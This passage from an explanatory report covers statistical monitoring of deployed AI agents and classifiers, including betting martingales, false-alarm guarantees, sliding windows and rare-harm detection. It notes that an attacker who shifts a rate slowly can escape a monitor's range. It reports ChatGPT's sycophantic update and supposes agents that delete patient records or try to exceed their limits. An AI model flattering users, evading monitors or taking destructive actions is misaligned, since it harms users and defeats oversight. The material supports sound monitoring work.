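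The shop won't know the figure is exactly 5%, and a slightly wrong model would make the null hypothesis false from the first day. Kurečka and colleagues therefore use a range for each probability in the model. The bet must be fair for every value in the range, so the bettor bets against the value closest to her estimate. If the range is 3% to 8%, the factors become 0.15/0.08 ≈ 1.88 and 0.85/0.92 ≈ 0.92. At a true rate of 15%, she needs about 111 refunds instead of 43.

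The range also addresses the conflict between fixed and moving limits. The rate can move within the range for any reason without making the hypothesis false. But the range does not follow the data, so an attacker who shifts the rate slowly will eventually push it to the edge. The drawback is that the shop may never be alerted to a rise from 3% to 8%. A fixed limit on the error rate has the same drawback, and WATCH has a similar one because it accepts shifts that its weights can describe. As with the limit on risk in the five-turn chats, the range has to hold after every history, not just on average.

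Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated systems with a finite number of states, such as an agent moving on a grid. In the 148 cases where the model was correct, fewer than 5% of runs raised a false alarm. Detection depended on what information the bettor used. In one example, an agent moves along a row of 13 cells, and a wind that the model omits pushes it to the right. A bettor that knew about the wind would need about 130 steps to raise the alarm. One that learned the odds separately for each cell needed about 2,100. One that used the cells' positions needed about 350, because it could apply what it learned in one cell to the others. A bettor that used only the probability the model had given each outcome could miss the wind altogether if the agent moved left and right equally often, because the errors would cancel out.

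Across all the experiments, the paper's general-purpose design missed 5% of the runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm, while two existing designs missed 16% and 22%. Text is harder to monitor because it has no finite list of possible messages. The shop would have to sort messages into a few categories and estimate their probabilities for each kind of history, and its monitor would miss any change that the categories did not capture.

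### Running the monitor when nothing is wrong

Before relying on any of these monitors, the shop should run the monitor on data from a period it considers normal and count the alarms. Han and Qu recommend this control for every claim of anytime validity, with the complete system run for the intended length of use. For a conformal martingale, the shop can then shuffle the saved scores and run the monitor again. Shuffling makes the scores exchangeable, so frequent alarms on the shuffled scores point to a fault in the monitor. If alarms are frequent only in the original order, normal traffic departs from the null hypothesis, through dependence or real change, and the shop needs a larger unit or a wider hypothesis.

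Two studies tested monitors for language systems on streams in which nothing changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) ran an ordinary significance test after every new score from a judge model, and the test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a conformal martingale and found a low false-alarm rate. The paper reports this rate as a measurement at the stream lengths tested, not a guarantee, because the usual proof does not cover a monitor that keeps reusing one reference set.

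Such a check needs a lot of data. Şenol notes that if n normal streams produce no alarm, the true false-alarm probability could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence. This upper bound is 78% for two streams and 22% for 12, and it takes 59 streams to bring it below 5%. Each stream must also be as long as the period the guarantee covers, so the shop could not verify a 5% limit over a whole year this way. It can more easily check an average run length. If alarms occur at a constant rate, 90 days (90,000 conversations) without one support an average run length of at least about 30,000 conversations, or one month.

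A monitor that never raises an alarm would pass this test. Şenol therefore advises checking first that a detector responds to a known change in streams of the intended length. The shop could replay a normal month, replace some of the agent's replies with ones that cite an abolished returns policy, and count the customers who would have received one before the alarm.

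## What formal guarantees add in practice

These two checks show roughly how often a monitor raises false alarms and which faults it catches, even if an engineer picked its threshold by looking at a chart. A proof adds a limit on false alarms that applies to every stream that meets the proof's assumptions, including streams longer than any the team has recorded. The value of that limit depends on whether the assumptions hold and on what staff do when an alarm sounds.

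### The case for requiring a guarantee

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should insist on such limits. They cite a review that found only 9% of the AI-based health care tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release. Clinicians usually check average performance by hand and at irregular intervals, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline. An average can also hide a decline that affects only one group of patients.

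By "statistically valid", Dolin and colleagues mean methods that state limits on their error rates, rest on assumptions fixed in advance and give reproducible results. They propose testing first whether the data have changed. If so, a second test asks whether performance has become worse by more than a tolerance τ, with the null hypothesis

old performance − new performance ≤ τ.

If accuracy was 92% and τ is five percentage points, the test raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that accuracy is now below 87%. A hospital and its vendor can agree on τ and the error rate before they see any results, which makes it harder to explain away a bad month.

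The tests Dolin and colleagues describe compare one sample from before deployment with one from after. A hospital that repeated them every morning would accumulate false alarms unless it used a sequential version. It would also get more false alarms if it monitored different patient groups separately, and Dolin and colleagues mention methods that limit these.

They limit their argument to predictive models, such as those for diagnosis and risk scores. They leave out language models because monitoring is still unsolved even for these simpler systems. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, extend the argument to deployed AI in general. They want auditors to state constraints on fairness or safety and then monitor the risk that a system violates them.

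One of their examples also shows a limit of this approach. US courts have used a program, COMPAS, to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than other defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across racial groups. A statistical auditing tool later supported both claims, because each side had used a different definition of fairness. A valid test can establish whether a system breaks a stated constraint, but people still have to choose the constraint. Vadlamani and colleagues add that researchers have defined safety less precisely than fairness.

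### What operators do now

The generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both explicitly require monitoring after deployment, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Operators have less guidance on how to do it. Rao and colleagues held three workshops for NIST in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and federal agency staff, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, uncertainty about how to set baselines and thresholds, and no clear plan for what to do after an alarm. One said that the uncertainty in monitoring results is "in fact, ignored". These remarks show that the problems exist, but they don't show how common they are.

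Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, which mostly describe thresholds, dashboards and automatic alerts. Monitoring of generative models also relies heavily on judge models and on people who read logs. Some sources use statistical tests, but simple thresholds are more prominent. Software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people choose the measures and investigate the alarms. A badly set threshold sends engineers so many alerts that they stop paying attention.

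There is little evidence that any of this works. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and nine report tests in live production. Most of the 45 are websites for monitoring tools. Half of the 94 sources cover generative AI. These come mainly from outside the academic literature, and most make claims without testing them. One vendor, for instance, reports that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but usage is not evidence that the product's alarms are correct.

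The review accepted only approaches that practitioners had built or used, or that came with evidence of real deployment. This excluded methods tested only on benchmarks or in simulations, including much of the research on conformal and betting monitors. So there is no good evidence on whether dashboards do better or worse than formal monitors in practice. Existing evaluations mostly measure detection and running costs, and rarely measure whether the people responsible for a system made better decisions.

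Human review also has limits. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that overseers have to interpret uncertain, changing signals, and that a repair may involve the data, the model or an added human check. A guarantee on false alarms helps staff interpret the signals, because they know how often to expect an alarm by chance, but it doesn't help them find the fault.

### Two declines that developers missed

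Two developers have described declines that their own checks missed. OpenAI reported that its usual evaluations looked good before it released the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, and that users who tried the update in a comparison test liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI later called releasing the update the wrong decision.

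A formal guarantee would probably not have changed that. A betting test on user ratings would have shown no decline, because the users were pleased. The company needed to measure sycophancy or be more willing to act on its testers' doubts.

Better statistics might have helped more in the second case. Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 describes three infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September. The first sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model when it began, and 16% in the worst hour at the end of August. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which did not capture the problems users were reporting. The bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, and engineers did not at first connect the complaints with a routine change in how they distributed traffic.

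A hypothetical example shows why such a bug is hard to detect. Suppose that 10% of replies are normally bad and that the bug makes half of the affected replies bad. The table shows how many labelled replies a bettor with the best stake typically needs to reach a wealth of 20.

| Replies monitored | Share bad | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| All, with 0.8% affected | 10.3% | about 53,000 |
| All, with 16% affected | 16.4% | about 150 |
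| Only those from the faulty servers | 50% | about 6 |

Monitoring each group of servers separately would speed up detection far more than any improvement in the bet. With many groups, the operator would need a higher threshold for each, but this would add little delay. For 100 groups, raising the threshold from 20 to 2,000 would increase the last figure from six labels to about 15.

### A martingale against a sliding window

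In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Jun Wen Leong compared a conformal martingale with a simpler method that many engineers would try first. He monitored four safety classifiers, which score how likely a prompt is to be unsafe: two small models he fine-tuned, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two much larger ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. In the main experiment, each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, which were mostly harmful prompts in unusual wording or known attacks.

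The simpler method keeps a sliding window of the last 100 or 200 scores and compares it with a fixed reference sample. For every score, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that score and tracks the largest difference between the two shares. If 90% of reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 60% of recent ones are, the difference at 0.1 is 30 percentage points. Leong used 50 normal streams to set an alarm threshold for each classifier that about 3% of those streams would exceed.

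The martingale turns each score into a conformal p-value, using 500 harmless scores as a fixed reference set, and multiplies the bettor's wealth by

0.3 × p^(−0.7).

The monitor starts a new bettor at every step and keeps the latest 50. A p-value of 0.5 roughly halves a bettor's wealth, and one of 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. The monitor raises an alarm when any bettor's wealth reaches 1,000, so three of the most extreme scores in a row are enough to trigger it.

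The martingale raised false alarms on at most 1% of normal streams for each of the four classifiers, with the same settings for all of them. The sliding window's rate ranged from 2% to 9.5%, although Leong had aimed for 3% each time. A threshold based on only 50 streams is imprecise, which may explain part of this spread. The test somewhat favored the martingale, because Leong drew its normal streams from the same 500 scores that served as its reference. The 1% figure is also not a proven limit, both because Leong reused one reference set and because the argument for a guarantee covers only the first 50 steps.

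The sliding window was usually better at detecting changes. The table shows the share of streams in which each method detected a gradual rise in shifted prompts to 20% of the traffic over 50 steps.

| Classifier | Martingale | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, recorded scores | 93% | 67–87% |
| DeBERTa, simulated scores | 80% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13% | 97% |
| ShieldGemma | 30% | 100% |

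The range in the first row comes from three ways of setting the window's threshold. The two larger classifiers give harmless prompts widely varying scores, so a harmful prompt stands out less. The comparison is a little unfair to the martingale, which might have detected more changes if Leong had allowed it as many false alarms as the window. He claims only that the martingale needs no separate tuning for each classifier, not that it detects changes better.

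Leong compared the sliding window's detection delay with that of another formal monitor, which bets on the average score. On 120 streams with an abrupt change, the window took 27.5 steps on average to raise an alarm and the betting test took 35.7. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the betting test was better at detecting weak changes, but Leong withdrew this claim after finding that the test had used 500 reference scores and the window only 100. When both used 500, the window was faster at every strength of change he tried.

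The choice of reference data could matter more than the choice of method. When Leong mixed in other harmless traffic, such as creative writing and long conversations, the sliding window's false-alarm rate on DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. A conformal martingale with the old reference set would also have lost its guarantee on the mixed traffic. These results fit the finding that one calibrated threshold could rival E-valuator on individual runs. But they concern changes in the classifiers' scores, and Leong did not test whether either method detects a fall in accuracy.

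### A million runs a day

A guarantee that holds exactly may still be of little use to the staff who answer the alarms. It limits the share of good runs that a monitor flags, but staff want to know what share of the alarms are real. The table compares the shop with a hypothetical large provider, where both use a run monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 80%.

| | Shop | Large provider |
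|---|---|---|
| Runs per day | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful runs | 50 (1 in 20) | 100 (1 in 10,000) |
| Real alarms | 40 | 80 |
| False alarms | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 81% | 0.8% |

If each alarm took two minutes to check, the provider would need 42 people working eight-hour shifts, and about one in every 126 runs they checked would be harmful.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12,500 for half of the alarms to be real at the same power. E-valuator's rule for setting a threshold would then require about 163,000 runs known to have ended well. The simpler rule, which limits the rate only on average over calibration sets, would require about 12,500.

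If the provider skipped the labelling and treated all past runs as good, the monitor would lose nearly all its power to detect harmful runs. Although 99.99% of past runs are good, 163,000 unchecked runs would include about 16 harmful ones. At this sample size the threshold is the highest score on record, so a new harmful run would trigger an alarm only if it scored higher than all 16. The chance of that is at most 1 in 17.

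A second check is more promising. Suppose a stronger judge model examines only the 10,000 or so flagged runs, and it also has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a power of 80%. If its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, about 164 alarms a day remain, of which 64 are real. If both models tend to flag the same harmless behaviour, many more false alarms will remain.

### Harm too rare to count

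Rare harm also slows down a monitor of the overall rate. Suppose the provider can accept harm in 1 run in 100,000, but the true rate has risen to 1 in 10,000. The best bet multiplies wealth by 10 after a harmful run and by about 0.99991 after any other. The average gain in the logarithm of wealth is

0.0001 × ln 10 + 0.9999 × ln 0.99991 ≈ 0.00014

per run. At that pace, the bettor typically needs about 21,000 labelled runs to reach a wealth of 20.

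If the provider's staff check 500 randomly chosen runs a day, this takes about 43 days, during which about 4,300 runs cause harm. The shop, which labels 20 runs a day, would need almost three years. Confirming that the rate is acceptable takes longer, because showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 labelled runs with no harmful ones.

The first harmful run multiplies the bettor's wealth by only 10, which is too little to trigger the alarm even if that run comes immediately. This is reasonable for wrong refunds, because one mistake is weak evidence about the rate. But when an event must never happen, such as an agent deleting a hospital's patient records, one case shows that something is wrong without a statistical test, so the alarm should not wait for a second.

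A run monitor could raise an alarm before the damage occurs, but it will sometimes fail. Suppose 1 run in a million would end in catastrophe and the monitor catches 99% of such runs. With a million runs a day, it will miss one about every 100 days.

For events of this kind, operators need safeguards that don't depend on recognising a bad run. The shop's refund tool blocks any payment above $200, whatever the agent intends. A hospital can withhold permission to delete records, require a person to approve irreversible actions, and keep backups outside the agent's reach. Such limits also make statistical monitoring easier, because they cap the loss from any one run. A monitor can then count how often the agent tries to exceed its limits. These attempts are more frequent than actual damage and don't need to be labelled by a person.

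### A trial of decisions

Nobody has yet shown in live use that a monitor with formal guarantees leads to better decisions than a carefully tuned threshold. Studies on stored data can't settle the question. The study of UCSF's clinical scribe, for example, replayed notes that clinicians had already corrected, so it could measure how soon an alarm came but not how the hospital would have responded.

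A suitable trial would randomly assign many organisations that run similar systems to one of two alarm rules. One group would use a betting monitor with a stated limit on false alarms, and the other would use a threshold that each organisation's engineers set from normal traffic and could adjust. Both groups would use the same scores, number of human labels and reference data. If their scores differed, a good result could be due to the scores rather than the guarantee.

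The main outcome should be the harm between the start of a fault and its repair. The researchers should also count the hours staff spend on alarms and how often they withdraw a version that was working properly. People who don't know which rule an organisation uses would grade a random sample of runs from every site to find faults that neither rule detected.

Real faults may be too rare for such a trial. Suppose repairing a fault takes ten days on average, with a standard deviation of ten days, and the guarantee shortens the average by three days. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 174 faults in each group, or 348 in total. If each organisation has two faults a year, a one-year trial would need 174 organisations. The researchers could shorten the trial by deliberately introducing faults into a copy of the system that staff believe is live.

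The guarantee could help even if its alarms came no sooner, because staff who know that false alarms are rare may investigate at once instead of waiting to see whether the chart recovers. If the trial found no difference in harm or staff time, organisations would have good reason to keep the simpler threshold and put the effort into better labels.
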